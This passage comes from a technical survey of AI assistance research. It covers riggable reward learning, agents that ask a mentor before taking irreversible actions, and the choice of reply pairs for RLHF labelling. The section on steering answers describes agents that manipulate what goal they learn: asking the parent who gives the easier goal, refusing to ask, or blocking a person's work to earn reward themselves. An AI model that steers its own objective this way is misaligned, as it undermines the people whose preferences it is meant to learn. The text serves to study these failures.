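Even an assistant with plenty of computing power can make mistakes if its model of the human is bad. In the Minecraft test, programs trained only to earn reward were poor substitutes for people. The one trained with PPO finished 99% of the house in 10 minutes, while human players finished 80%, and it predicted their individual actions badly. The model that only imitated people predicted their actions well but finished 41%, because its small errors built up. The combined model finished 75%, and the researchers used it to train the assistant in the human study. All of this relied on recordings of five people.

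A user may also be unsure of her own preferences, although the model assumes that she knows θ from the start. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) lets a robot help a simulated person who is still finding out which options she likes. When the robot modelled her learning correctly, it improved the results of all four imperfect learning rules tested. But the pair could do worse than the person alone if the robot assumed that she already knew what she liked and only made occasional mistakes. In the pie example, a user who has never tried cherry pie can't reliably say whether she wants it, so the robot might do better to bake her a small one.

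*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) avoids the problem by not estimating the person's goal, on the grounds that even a slightly wrong estimate can cause serious harm. Its assistant instead tries to increase the person's influence over what happens next. In the kitchen, that might mean making the dough and setting out all three fruits. This assistant is less likely to act on a false belief about what she likes, but it leaves her to do the part of the job that depends on her taste.

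### When the agent can steer the answers

An agent that learns its goal while pursuing it may find that some answers would give it an easier goal. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever goal the first answer gives. The banker's goal is easy to achieve and brings a reward of 10, while the doctor's goal brings a reward of 1.

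Suppose the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The child can then choose the goal by choosing whom to ask, and asking the mother brings 9 more reward. The child would ask her even if asking her reduced the reward by 1 under both goals, since 10 − 1 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "riggable" if the agent's behaviour can change which goal it should expect to end up with.

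They trained agents on a small grid with a mother and a father in different squares, money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Every move cost 0.1, and they took the mother's answer to be the correct one. Three kinds of bad behaviour appeared:

- **Pointless questions.** When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent still walked over to ask her before collecting the money. It earned 9.5, while going straight to the money would have earned 9.9.
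- **Refusing to ask.** When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent asked neither. As long as it had not asked, its rule gave each goal a 50% weight, so it went for the money and credited itself with 4.9. By the correct goal it earned −0.1.
- **Asking the wrong person.** When each parent was equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the agent asked the father because he was nearer. It expected 5.2 but earned 2.45 on average by the mother's standard. An agent that walked to the mother would have earned 5.0.

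The last case is not riggable, because either parent gives each answer half the time. But the agent can still influence what it learns, so the researchers define a stricter condition. A process is "uninfluenceable" if the answers only reveal a fact that was true whatever the agent did. For example, if the parents always agree, asking either one reveals what they both think.

Assistance games meet this condition in theory. The goal θ is fixed before the first step, and the assistant scores its plans by θ, not by what the person says. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the person wants apple, its belief after a question, averaged over the possible answers, is still 50%. So it can't expect to shift its belief in a convenient direction, and has no reason to delay a question because it might dislike the answer.

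This protection worked in the Minecraft test because the program had the blueprint and could count the correct blocks. Most of what people want has no such blueprint, so developers would have to use something else, such as a person's approval at the end, and an assistant could then gain by influencing that approval. People's preferences also change, partly because of what assistants show them, but the model keeps θ fixed. Small changes to the reward can also do damage. To help PPO learn, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, and they warn that this might give it an incentive to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

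An advantage of learning the goal first is that the agent has nothing to gain from one answer over another, as long as it chooses its questions only to learn as much as possible and finishes asking before it starts work. But it gives up the benefits of the dough-first plan.

Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy that lets the agent keep learning as it works. They define the agent's goal as whatever it would have learned by following a fixed default policy. In the grid, the default was to walk straight to the mother, so the goal became whatever she would say, and the agent asked her only when it didn't already know. This makes any learning process uninfluenceable, but somebody has to specify in advance the default policy, what counts as asking, and who counts as a parent. The researchers also concede that a learning process people can change while the agent is running will almost certainly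 be riggable. Designers who want to correct an agent later will therefore find it hard to rule out steering altogether.

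## Asking for help when a mistake cannot be undone

The guarantees in the earlier cases depend on the agent getting another chance after a mistake, as when a robot that bakes the wrong pie can bake the right one tomorrow. Cutting an artery or hitting a pedestrian cannot be undone, so a surgical robot or a self-driving car has to find out what is safe before it acts.

### Why trial and error has no guarantee

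*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an agent with two actions, a and b. In one environment, a earns 1 at every step, while b leads to a state where the agent earns 0 forever. In a second environment, the effects are swapped. The agent can't tell which environment it is in. If it starts with a with probability p, then over T steps it loses about (1 − p)T on average in the first environment and pT in the second. So in at least one of them, it loses on average half or more of what it could have earned. More steps don't reduce this fraction, because a wrong first action can't be undone.

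Ordinary exploration makes matters worse. Kosoy points out that an algorithm which keeps trying random actions will eventually enter every trap it encounters.

Researchers usually avoid the problem of mistakes that cannot be undone. Some assume that the agent can recover from any mistake, and others return it to the start after each episode. Researchers also commonly measure regret only against what the agent could still earn after its past mistakes. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object that under this measure an agent stuck forever in the worst possible state counts as a success, since nothing it does there makes any difference.

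Sublinear regret can also be too weak a target. In the bandit with paid reports, regret of order T^(2/3) was good because the average loss per round fell to zero. Suppose instead that the agent's loss at each step is the chance of a disaster that ends the run. If its regret is √T over a million steps, the average risk is 0.001 per step. The chance of finishing the run is then 0.999^1,000,000, or about e^(−1000), which is practically zero. For a 99% chance of finishing, the average risk has to be about 1 in 100 million per step. The agent's total risk, not just its average risk per step, has to shrink as the horizon grows.

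### A model of avoiding catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, built a model around this stricter target. At each step the agent sees an input, such as a traffic situation, and either picks an action or asks a mentor. The payoff μ of an action is the chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product

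μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T,

and its regret is the mentor's product minus its own, with both calculated on the same inputs. The goal is for this regret to fall to zero as T grows, while the number of queries grows more slowly than T.

The agent never observes a payoff. After a safe drive, for example, nobody can tell whether the risk of a crash was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. The agent therefore learns only from the mentor, who shows it the action they would take in the current situation, and the agent then takes that action.

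This kind of query gives the agent a safe action without revealing the mentor's preferences. The agent doesn't learn what the mentor hoped to achieve, how dangerous the alternatives were or whether one of them was just as safe. The action is also safe only if the mentor's judgement is sound.

The model has no query cost c. Plaut and colleagues count queries separately from regret, and in the 2025 paper they explain that it is unclear how to trade one off against the other.

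To use an answer more than once, the agent needs to apply it to similar situations. The researchers assume what they call local generalization. If the mentor would take action a in situation x and action a′ in a similar situation x′, then taking a′ in x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a fixed number.

### Why similar situations are not enough

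Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that any agent whose number of queries grows more slowly than T has worst-case regret approaching 1. In this worst case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe, although the mentor never does.

In the proof, each input is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The researchers divide this range into equal sections and toss a coin for each section to decide which action is perfectly safe there. The other action is also safe at the edges of the section, but its payoff dips to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle, where f is the number of sections. Since both actions are safe at the edges, the payoffs change gradually, as local generalization requires. But an answer in one section gives no information about any other, so the agent can only guess in a section where it has never asked.

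This works only if the number of sections is neither too small nor too large. If there are few, the agent can ask about each one. If there are as many sections as steps, the dips are so shallow that an agent that is wrong every time still gets through with probability at least about e^(−L/2), or 61% when L is 1. The paper therefore uses a number in between, roughly √(queries × T).

Suppose L is 1 and the agent asks T^(2/3) questions. In a million steps, it asks 10,000 questions. There are 100,000 sections, so at least 90,000 remain unexplored. The agent makes the wrong choice on about 450,000 steps, each with an average risk of 1 in 400,000. Its chance of avoiding irreversible harm is about e^(−1.125), or 32%. With a billion steps and a million questions, that chance drops to about 2%.

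The mentor's behaviour in this example gets more complicated as the task gets longer, because each new section adds another arbitrary choice. The positive result depends on the assumption that the mentor follows a policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn.

One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy matching each possible assignment of two actions. For example, the class of rules "brake if the gap to the car ahead is below some limit" has a VC dimension of 1. For any single gap, some rule brakes and another doesn't, but for two different gaps, no rule brakes at the longer one and carries on at the shorter one.

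A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are "smooth", which means that nobody can aim them too precisely. Otherwise, an opponent could keep choosing gaps longer than any at which the mentor is known to brake but shorter than any at which the mentor is known to carry on, and the agent might never stop making mistakes. The inputs can be anything if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes such an opponent can force.

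### An algorithm that asks about unfamiliar situations

The agent starts with a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class, and gives each policy the same weight. The designers choose a small number ε, and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe an input. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. With probability p = 1/√(εT), it asks the mentor and reduces the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
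2. If it did not ask, it draws one policy at random, with heavier policies more likely, and sees which action that policy proposes.
3. It looks through its stored answers for the most similar input where the mentor took the proposed action.
4. If that input is further away than ε^(1/n), it asks the mentor, does what the mentor does and stores the answer.
5. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

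The weights come from Hedge, a standard learning algorithm, and limit how often the agent's choice differs from the mentor's. The distance test limits the risk each such mistake adds. Total regret is at most the number of mistakes times the risk of each.

This example ignores constants and logarithms. It has a million steps, one dimension, L = 1 and inputs that span a range of 1, so the researchers' choice of ε is 0.0001. The agent asks at random on one step in ten, or about 100,000 times, and asks another 10,000 questions about unfamiliar inputs. It makes about 100 mistakes, each adding a risk of at most 0.0001, so its regret is about 0.01.

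Neither part would be enough alone. Hedge by itself would still make 100 mistakes, any of which could be fatal. An agent that used only the distance test might add a risk of 0.0001 at each of the million steps, for a total of 100. To reduce the total to 0.01, it would need a distance limit of 0.00000001, and covering the whole range at that spacing would take 100 million answers.

In n dimensions, the bounds on regret and queries are of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), respectively. In one dimension, these are T^(−1/3) and T^(5/6). The table gives the figures for a million steps.

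| Dimensions (n) | Mistakes | Distance limit | Regret | Random queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 251,000 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 720,000 |

In ten dimensions, the guarantee is very weak. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe could be 52 percentage points below the mentor's. The agent could also ask another 518,000 questions about unfamiliar inputs, so the bound doesn't even rule out asking at every step. The guarantee is weak because the number of answers needed to cover a space rises very quickly with its dimensions. At a spacing of 0.1, it takes about 10 answers to cover one dimension and about 10 billion to cover ten. The task would have to last 10^42 steps to get the regret down to 0.01 in ten dimensions.

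In one dimension, a task 64 times as long needs 32 times as many queries, compared with 16 times as many reports in the worst case of the bandit. Yet the agent's total added risk falls to a quarter of that for the shorter task. Risk still builds up during any single run, but the total is lower because the designers, knowing that the task is longer, set a stricter distance limit and have the agent ask more questions.

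Because the agent never sees payoffs, its behaviour doesn't depend on them, and the same guarantee covers every kind of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. Nobody has to write down in advance what counts as a catastrophe. But the agent needs to measure how similar two situations are in a way that reflects their risks. In the 2025 paper's example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, the agent needs a measure that treats those two spots as very different.

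### Earning reward as well as avoiding catastrophe

An agent that only has to avoid catastrophe doesn't have to get anything done. The 2024 model also calculates the mentor's risk in the situations the agent reaches. If a car drives itself into a spot where even the mentor would probably crash, the model assigns no regret to that step, even if the car chose a bad route.

Plaut and colleagues therefore ended the 2024 paper by asking whether regret and mentor queries can both be sublinear in T in an MDP with irreversible actions and only one attempt. In their 2025 paper, they answered yes, under assumptions much like the earlier ones. Local generalization now requires that if the agent copies what the mentor would do in a similar state, it reaches each possible next state with nearly the same probability as if it had taken the mentor's action for its actual state.

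Regret in the new model compares a run by the mentor with a separate run by the agent from the same starting point. If the mentor reaches a good state and the agent falls into a trap at the first step, the agent loses reward at every later step, so its regret is close to T. Sublinear regret is a strong enough target because an agent can achieve it only if it rarely falls into such traps early on.

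The proof reuses the algorithm for avoiding catastrophe with different settings. It treats any departure from the mentor's likely path as a catastrophe, and a departure can cost at most all the remaining reward. Regret is therefore at most about T times the bound on total added risk. That bound is now of order T^(−1/(2n+2)), so both regret and queries are of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

In one dimension this is T^(3/4), or about 32,000 for a million steps. If each step can earn up to 1, the agent earns at most about 3% less than the mentor on average. That average is consistent with a 3% chance of losing everything at the start.

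A better bound on mistakes lets the agent ask fewer questions than before. The 2024 proof allows about 1/p² mistakes when the agent asks at random with probability p. The 2025 proof lowers this to about 1/p by using the fact that the class includes the mentor's own policy, which never disagrees with the mentor. With p = 0.1, the bound falls from 100 mistakes to 10. With the 2024 settings, the newer proof would therefore put the added risk at about 0.001 instead of 0.01. The 2025 settings instead use the better bound to reduce queries, with an added risk of about 0.03.

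In ten dimensions, both bounds are still about 534,000 for a million steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds are "only barely sublinear" and say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Listing enough policies to approximate the class takes a great deal of computation, and the distance test amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build. The agent also learns only by asking, so the mentor has to cover every kind of situation during the run. Plaut and colleagues suggest that examples recorded before the run could greatly reduce queries.

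### Agents that keep a list of possible worlds

An agent doesn't need a measure of similarity if it has a list of ways the world might work. It starts with a prior probability for each and updates these probabilities as it learns. Cohen and Hutter use this Bayesian approach in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Kosoy uses it too, but with an agent that asks for help for a different reason.

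Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent takes the most probable world-models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It judges each plan by its worst result across those models and prefers the plan whose worst result is highest. To decide whether to defer to the mentor, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if the mentor's result exceeds the worst-case result of its own preferred plan by more than a random positive amount, or if that worst-case result is zero.

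Suppose the agent's best plan has a worst-case value of 0.5 and the drawn mentor would get 0.8. If the random amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent defers with 15% probability.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, unless the mentor's action causes it. Suppose the event is an explosion. The agent's list of possible worlds includes the true one and a false one that matches it until the first explosion, after which the reward is zero forever. Until something explodes, the agent cannot tell the two apart, so the false world's probability stays a fixed fraction of the true world's. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering the false world, and every plan that causes an explosion has a worst case of zero. The agent then picks another plan or defers to the mentor.

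The probability that this protection fails is at most

(1 − β)/(c × w),

where w is the prior probability of the true world and c is the false world's probability as a fraction of w. If both are 1%, keeping the chance of failure below 1% requires β to be 0.999999. The designers can raise w by having the mentor act for a while first.

The proof doesn't use the fact that explosions are bad, so a very pessimistic agent also avoids new things that would be harmless or useful. It can still improve on the mentor in familiar situations. In one example, heads earns twice as much as tails, but the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. The agent learns to choose heads more often. In the long run, its plans are worth at least as much as the mentor's policy, and the probability of deferring falls to zero. But Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long this takes. The agent's prior must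 also give some probability to both the true world and the mentor's actual policy. A list of all computable worlds should be large enough, but no computer could work through it, so practical systems can only approximate this agent.

Kosoy's agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor. The agent starts by giving every hypothesis the same probability, and one of them must be true. From time to time, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, the agent checks whether any hypothesis it has not yet rejected implies that the advisor would never take that action. If so, it delegates the choice to the advisor.

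This works because the advisor never enters a trap. An action is safe if the advisor might take it under every remaining hypothesis and the true hypothesis is among them. The agent drops hypotheses that become very improbable, so the bound on regret includes a term for the small chance that it drops the true one.

The advisor only has to avoid traps and take a best action with some minimum probability, such as 10%. In a bandit, where no action is a trap, even an advisor who chose at random would meet this standard. An agent that always delegated could therefore earn little. In the models of Plaut and colleagues, by contrast, an agent that always asks has no regret.

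Kosoy measures the horizon by a discount factor γ. The agent's regret, as a share of the largest possible reward, is of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the agent delegates about (1 − γ)^(−1/4) times. If γ is 0.999999, a horizon of about a million steps, these expressions are about 0.03 and 32. The regret matches that of the 2025 algorithm in one dimension, but the agent asks 32 questions instead of 32,000.

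The comparison makes Kosoy's agent look better than it should because it leaves out a large factor. With ten hypotheses, two actions and an advisor who takes a best action just over 10% of the time, that factor is at least 72. This puts the bound on regret above 1, so it guarantees nothing at this horizon. The factor also grows faster than the number of hypotheses, and ten is very few for a robot in a hospital. Kosoy's result covers only environments with a finite number of states, while the algorithms of Plaut and colleagues can handle situations that never repeat exactly.

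### How safe and available the mentor must be

Both papers by Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with the mentor, so the guarantee is worthless if the mentor is reckless. Suppose a mentor causes a catastrophe once in 10 million steps. Over a million steps, the mentor has about a 90% chance of avoiding one, and an agent with a regret of 0.01 has about an 89% chance. Over 100 million steps, the mentor's chance falls to about 0.005%, so the agent has almost no regret whatever it does. A longer task therefore needs a safer mentor as well as more queries. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

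Cohen and Hutter warn against relying on a person to watch the agent and step in, because that person may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster. People may avoid such sequences in their own work only because the sequences are too complicated to carry out by accident. Asking what the mentor would do avoids this problem, but the mentor sometimes has to take over in the middle of a job. A surgeon who is very safe in her own operations may be less safe when she takes over one that a robot has begun in an unfamiliar way.

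The mentor also has to be on call for the whole run. If each step lasts a second, a million steps take about 12 days. In the one-dimensional example, the 2024 agent would ask at random every 10 seconds on average, and the 2025 agent every 32 seconds. These questions don't become rarer over time, because the probability of asking at random stays the same throughout the run. The promised self-sufficiency means only that an agent with a longer task asks on a smaller share of its steps. Cohen and Hutter's agent does ask less as time passes, but nobody can predict when it will need the mentor again.

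The theorems also assume that the agent can wait for an answer before it acts. A surgical robot may be able to hold still for a minute, but a car in fast traffic has to do something while its backup driver looks up. Braking may be a reasonable default, but the theorems don't cover it, so its safety depends on the designers' judgement.

If no mentor is available, an agent might learn caution from mistakes that are bad but survivable. Plaut and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who is more careful about food after getting food poisoning. The agents in their paper can't learn this way because they observe no rewards, so they would never find out that the food had made anyone ill.

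## Choosing which replies people compare when training language models

A bad reply that a language model writes during training usually does no lasting harm, because only the person rating it sees it and developers can train the model not to repeat it. The limiting factor is people's time, since training can use hundreds of thousands of their judgements. Developers therefore want to ask people to compare the replies that will teach the model the most.

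### How preference training works

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which does for text what Christiano and colleagues did for clips of Atari games. Developers start with a model that has learned to imitate good replies, and then repeat four steps:

1. The model writes at least two replies to a prompt, such as a user's question.
2. A person compares two of them and picks the better one.
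3. A reward model learns to predict such choices.
4. A learning program adjusts the language model, which is the policy here, so that it writes replies with a higher predicted reward.

Most of the theory treats a whole reply as one action and assumes that it doesn't affect the next prompt. This makes the problem a contextual bandit, where the horizon T is the number of labelling rounds. Looking far ahead therefore means having people compare two unusual replies now to improve replies in later rounds, rather than planning the next turn of a conversation.

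These models usually have no query cost c either. A person compares two replies in every round, so the agent only decides which two.

Step 4 normally includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, also called the reference model. The policy maximises

average reward − β × drift,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The drift is the average, over the new model's replies, of log(new probability ÷ old probability), which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable.

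Suppose the starting model gives two replies equally often, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, for an average of 0.5. A model that always gave the better reply would have an average reward of 1, but its drift would be log 2, or 0.69. With β = 1, its total would be 0.31, less than the 0.5 it would get by not changing. With β = 0.1, its total would be 0.93. In general, the best policy multiplies each reply's old probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. In this example, it gives the better reply 73% of the time when β is 1, and gives the worse reply only about once in 22,000 times when β is 0.1.

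Developers tend to use weak penalties. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) cites values of about 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows instructions.

### Old replies, fresh replies and chosen replies

In offline RLHF, all the replies come from the starting model. People compare them once, and training then uses this fixed dataset. As the model improves, it produces replies unlike any that people have compared, so the reward model has to extrapolate from the earlier comparisons to score them.

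Online RLHF avoids this by having people compare replies from the current model. The replies vary because the model samples its words partly at random, but nobody selects them to make the comparison informative. A third approach is to generate many fresh replies and pick the pair whose comparison should be most informative.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared all three approaches at Google DeepMind. They trained a 9-billion-parameter version of the language model Gemma on 200,000 prompts about topics such as writing, coding and mathematics. In place of human raters, they used a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It gave each reply a reward, converted the difference between the two rewards into a probability of choosing each reply, using the formula that Christiano and colleagues used, and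 then chose at random according to those probabilities.

The online versions updated both models after every 64 comparisons. Earlier online methods tended to get worse after a certain amount of training. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with an "affirmative nudge", a small positive number added to every training signal. Without the nudge, a reply with a 60% chance of winning gets a signal of 0.1 and its rival gets −0.1. A nudge of 0.02 would change these to 0.12 and −0.08.

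To choose pairs, they added 100 small networks to the reward model, which increased its size by less than 5%. Each network starts from different random settings and learns from the same comparisons. Their predictions become similar where the comparisons provide enough evidence, but still differ elsewhere. For each prompt, the language model writes 16 replies, which make 120 possible pairs. Each network predicts the probability that a person would prefer the first reply in a pair, and the program asks people to compare the pair for which these predictions vary most.

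If half the networks predict 90% and half predict 10%, the variance is 0.16. If they all predict 50%, meaning the replies are equally good, the variance is 0. In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The method selected "positive" and "Neutral" for comparison. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a person's choice between those would teach the model almost nothing.

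### Label savings, measured and projected

In tests, the model trained on chosen pairs did as well with fewer than 20,000 labels as the offline model did with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues note that earlier studies, which used a much narrower range of prompts, had reported cutting the number of labels by a factor of two to five.

The tenfold saving isn't due to the choice of pairs alone, because the offline method also lacked fresh replies and continual updates. The online version with randomly chosen pairs is the fairer comparison for isolating the effect of choosing pairs. It did better than offline training but worse than the version with chosen pairs, though the researchers don't report how many labels each change saved. The simulated rater also judged the final models, so some of the improvement may be specific to that rater.

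The paper's most striking figure, a thousandfold saving, is a projection. For each method, the researchers fitted a curve of the form

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of labels, a and b are constants, and the win rate is how often the rater would prefer the trained model's reply to the starting model's. By these curves, a million labels with chosen pairs would match a billion labels offline. There were only 200,000 training prompts, so the second figure is 5,000 times beyond the data.

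Such a projection is very sensitive to the exponents. By the rounded figures, a 50-fold increase in labels for the new method, from 20,000 to a million, would match a 5,000-fold increase for the offline method. That requires the new method's exponent b to be about 2.2 times the offline method's. If it were 1.8 times as large, a million labels would match about 230 million offline labels, a 230-fold saving. The tenfold saving is good evidence that the method works with this simulated rater, but the thousandfold saving still needs testing.

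### Comparisons that miss the important gap

High uncertainty about a pair of replies doesn't guarantee that asking people to compare them will improve the policy. Li and Yan found this problem in three earlier optimistic methods, VPO, XPO and SELM.

In Li and Yan's first example, reply A is worth 1, replies B and C are worth 0, and the starting model gives each equally often. VPO judges replies against a fixed standard, which here is mostly A, but it draws both replies for a comparison from the current model. If the first pair doesn't include A, an optimistic agent has no evidence about A and can assume that B or C is far better. It then almost stops producing A and keeps comparing B with C, which can't show how either compares with A.

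Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 16%, the agent loses at least 0.5 per round for about

e^(r/β)/2

rounds, where r is the largest reward the agent considers possible. With r = 1 and β = 0.1, that is 11,000 rounds. With β = 0.02, it is more than 10^21.

XPO and SELM in effect use the starting model as the standard. The fix this suggests, comparing each new reply with one from the starting model, fails if that model is poor. Suppose it nearly always gives a terrible reply, and two rare replies are both far better. Each of them beats the terrible one almost every time, so the comparisons don't show which of the two is better. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) makes a related criticism, proving that existing exploration bonuses can fail to favour uncertain replies at all once the training objective includes a drift penalty.

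Li and Yan's own method draws one reply from the current policy and one from the previous round's policy, and uses the latest policy as its standard. The current policy favours replies that might beat those of the previous one, so comparing the two replies directly tests the difference in reward that led the agent to change. The standard improves over time, which keeps the comparisons from becoming too easy.

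They prove that regret over T rounds grows as

T^((β+1)/(β+2)),

apart from other factors. Regret here counts the drift penalty as well as the reward. If β = 1, the exponent is 2/3, which gives 10,000 over a million rounds. With β = 0.02, the exponent is about 0.505 and the figure is about 1,070, close to the 1,000 that √T would give.

An exponent of 2/3 also appeared in the bandit with paid reports, where it came from balancing fees against poor choices. Li and Yan's model has no fee, and their exponent depends on the strength of the drift penalty. If each comparison had a fee of c, the total fees would be cT, which grows faster than the regret, so their result can't be used to decide when to stop asking.

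The bound is only an upper limit, so it also doesn't prove that exploration has to be this slow. VPO, XPO and SELM have bounds of order √T, but with factors that grow exponentially with terms such as r/β. Li and Yan conjecture that removing such factors always requires a slower rate, and they leave open whether their own rate is the best possible.

The proof also covers only a bandit problem without prompts, and its bound grows with a power of the number of possible replies, which is small in a typical bandit problem but enormous for text. The paper contains no experiments with language models, so its main practical value is its advice about which replies to compare.

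### A bonus for unfamiliar comparisons

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DEPO, a method that bases exploration on a record of what people have already compared. DEPO represents each reply by 512 numbers from inside the starting model. It uses the difference between two replies' numbers to calculate an uncertainty score for the pair, the same kind of score that REGIME used to choose pairs of policies. The score falls as people compare more pairs with similar differences.

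DEPO builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DEPO adds a bonus that makes replies more likely, and the uncertainty changes how strongly it does so. This mainly helps replies that training has made less likely. If a reply's score, β × log(new probability ÷ old probability), has fallen to −3, an uncertainty of 2 makes the bonus's effect more than four times as strong. For a reply with a score of +1, the same uncertainty cuts the effect to about a quarter. So DEPO mostly helps keep training from ruling out a kind of reply after a few bad results.

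Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds of training on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, using a reward model instead of human raters. On AlpacaEval 2, where another language model judges replies to general instructions, the starting model scored 10.2. After three rounds, DPO reached 36.1, XPO 38.2, a newer optimistic method called POPO 40.1, and DEPO 41.6. In a programming test, a separate program ran the code and selected whichever answer passed more tests. DEPO solved 18.8% of the medium problems on the first attempt, compared with 14.5% for DPO.

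DEPO loses its advantage over DPO when the bonus is too small or too large. On prompts like those used in training, DEPO's replies beat the starting model's 74.1% of the time. This win rate fell to 72.2% with a tenth of the bonus and 72.4% with twice the bonus, about the same as DPO's 72.5%.

Another of their tests supports Li and Yan's warning about comparisons with the starting model. The average reward after three rounds was 0.21 when both replies came from the current model, but −2.63 when one came from the previous round's model and the other from the starting model.

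The theory behind DEPO is weaker than these results. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the part of regret due to exploration that grows as d√T, where d is the number of features. If the comparisons are diverse, they prove a bound that grows as √(dT/γ), where γ measures the diversity, and they present this as a possible improvement. But they assume that ψ never has a length above 1, so γ can't exceed 1/d. The second bound therefore grows at least as fast as d√T, and any improvement is at most logarithmic.

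### Asking people only about disputed prompts

All of these methods need a label for every pair they select. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) lets the agent skip the question when it can already predict the answer, so the agent again has to choose whether to ask.

For each prompt, AERO generates 20 replies, and each of 20 small reward networks picks one as the best. If all 20 networks pick the same reply, their disagreement is 0. If they split evenly between two replies, it is 0.69. In each batch of 128 prompts, Otsu's method, a standard statistical rule, finds the threshold that best separates low disagreement from high. AERO sends the prompts above the threshold to a rater and labels the others using the networks' average prediction. It trains the language model on both kinds of label but the reward networks only on the rater's, so that they aren't trained on their own predictions.

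AERO also drops pairs that look evenly matched. *S-EPOA* had shown that choosing pairs by disagreement tends to favour these. AERO's filter measures the uncertainty of each network's own prediction, and rejects a pair if the typical network gives each reply a 29% to 71% chance of winning. A pair passes if half the networks give the first reply a 90% chance and half give it 10%, because each prediction is confident and a label would show which half is right.

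The table compares AERO with ordinary online DPO and with SEA, an earlier method that also uses an ensemble of reward networks and some labels it generates itself. The scores are from AlpacaEval 2, corrected for reply length.

| Starting model | Online DPO: labels, score | SEA: labels, score | AERO: labels, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 64,000, 8.8 | 45,300, 11.5 | 27,300, 11.7 |
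| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 64,000, 12.9 | 45,300, 14.2 | 31,500, 15.3 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 38,400, 40.5 | 27,300, 44.4 | 18,300, 44.4 |

AERO used about 30% to 40% fewer labels than SEA and scored about the same or slightly better. To check that the choice of prompts mattered, the researchers also tried sending the same share of prompts to the rater at random. Over three runs, random selection had a lower average win rate than AERO at every number of labels they compared. The results on a harder test, Arena-Hard, were inconclusive. After a correction for style, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 17.2 with AERO, 17.7 with online DPO and 17.0 before either kind of training.

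AERO's own labels were often wrong. Of the 6,381 that the researchers checked, only 76.4% matched the rater's. The method also moves part of the expense from labels to computing. Across three runs with the smallest model, it needed 110,000 fewer labels than online DPO but about 93 more GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). It therefore saves money if a GPU-hour costs less than about 1,200 labels.

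Otsu's method doesn't account for the query cost or the number of rounds left. It compares the prompts in a batch only with each other, so it can keep sending prompts to the rater even when the networks are fairly sure about all of them. After a short initial period, it sent between 19% and 66% of each batch to the rater, and the networks' average disagreement didn't fall over the run. The researchers also tried sending a fixed 15% of prompts. That version used 10,400 labels and beat the starting model 66% of the time, while AERO used about 27,000 labels and beat it about 64% of the time. This suggests that AERO asks more often than it needs to, although the researchers ran the test only once and the rater that supplied the labels also judged the result. The rules for paid bandit reports, which weigh the fee against the remaining rounds, would be a natural replacement.

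### Whether the drift penalty already makes the model explore

Deliberate exploration may be unnecessary if the drift penalty keeps the model's replies varied enough. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this claim. Its "greedy" agent fits a preference model to the comparisons so far and adopts the best policy under that model, with no bonus for uncertainty. The next comparison is between one reply from that policy and one from the starting model.

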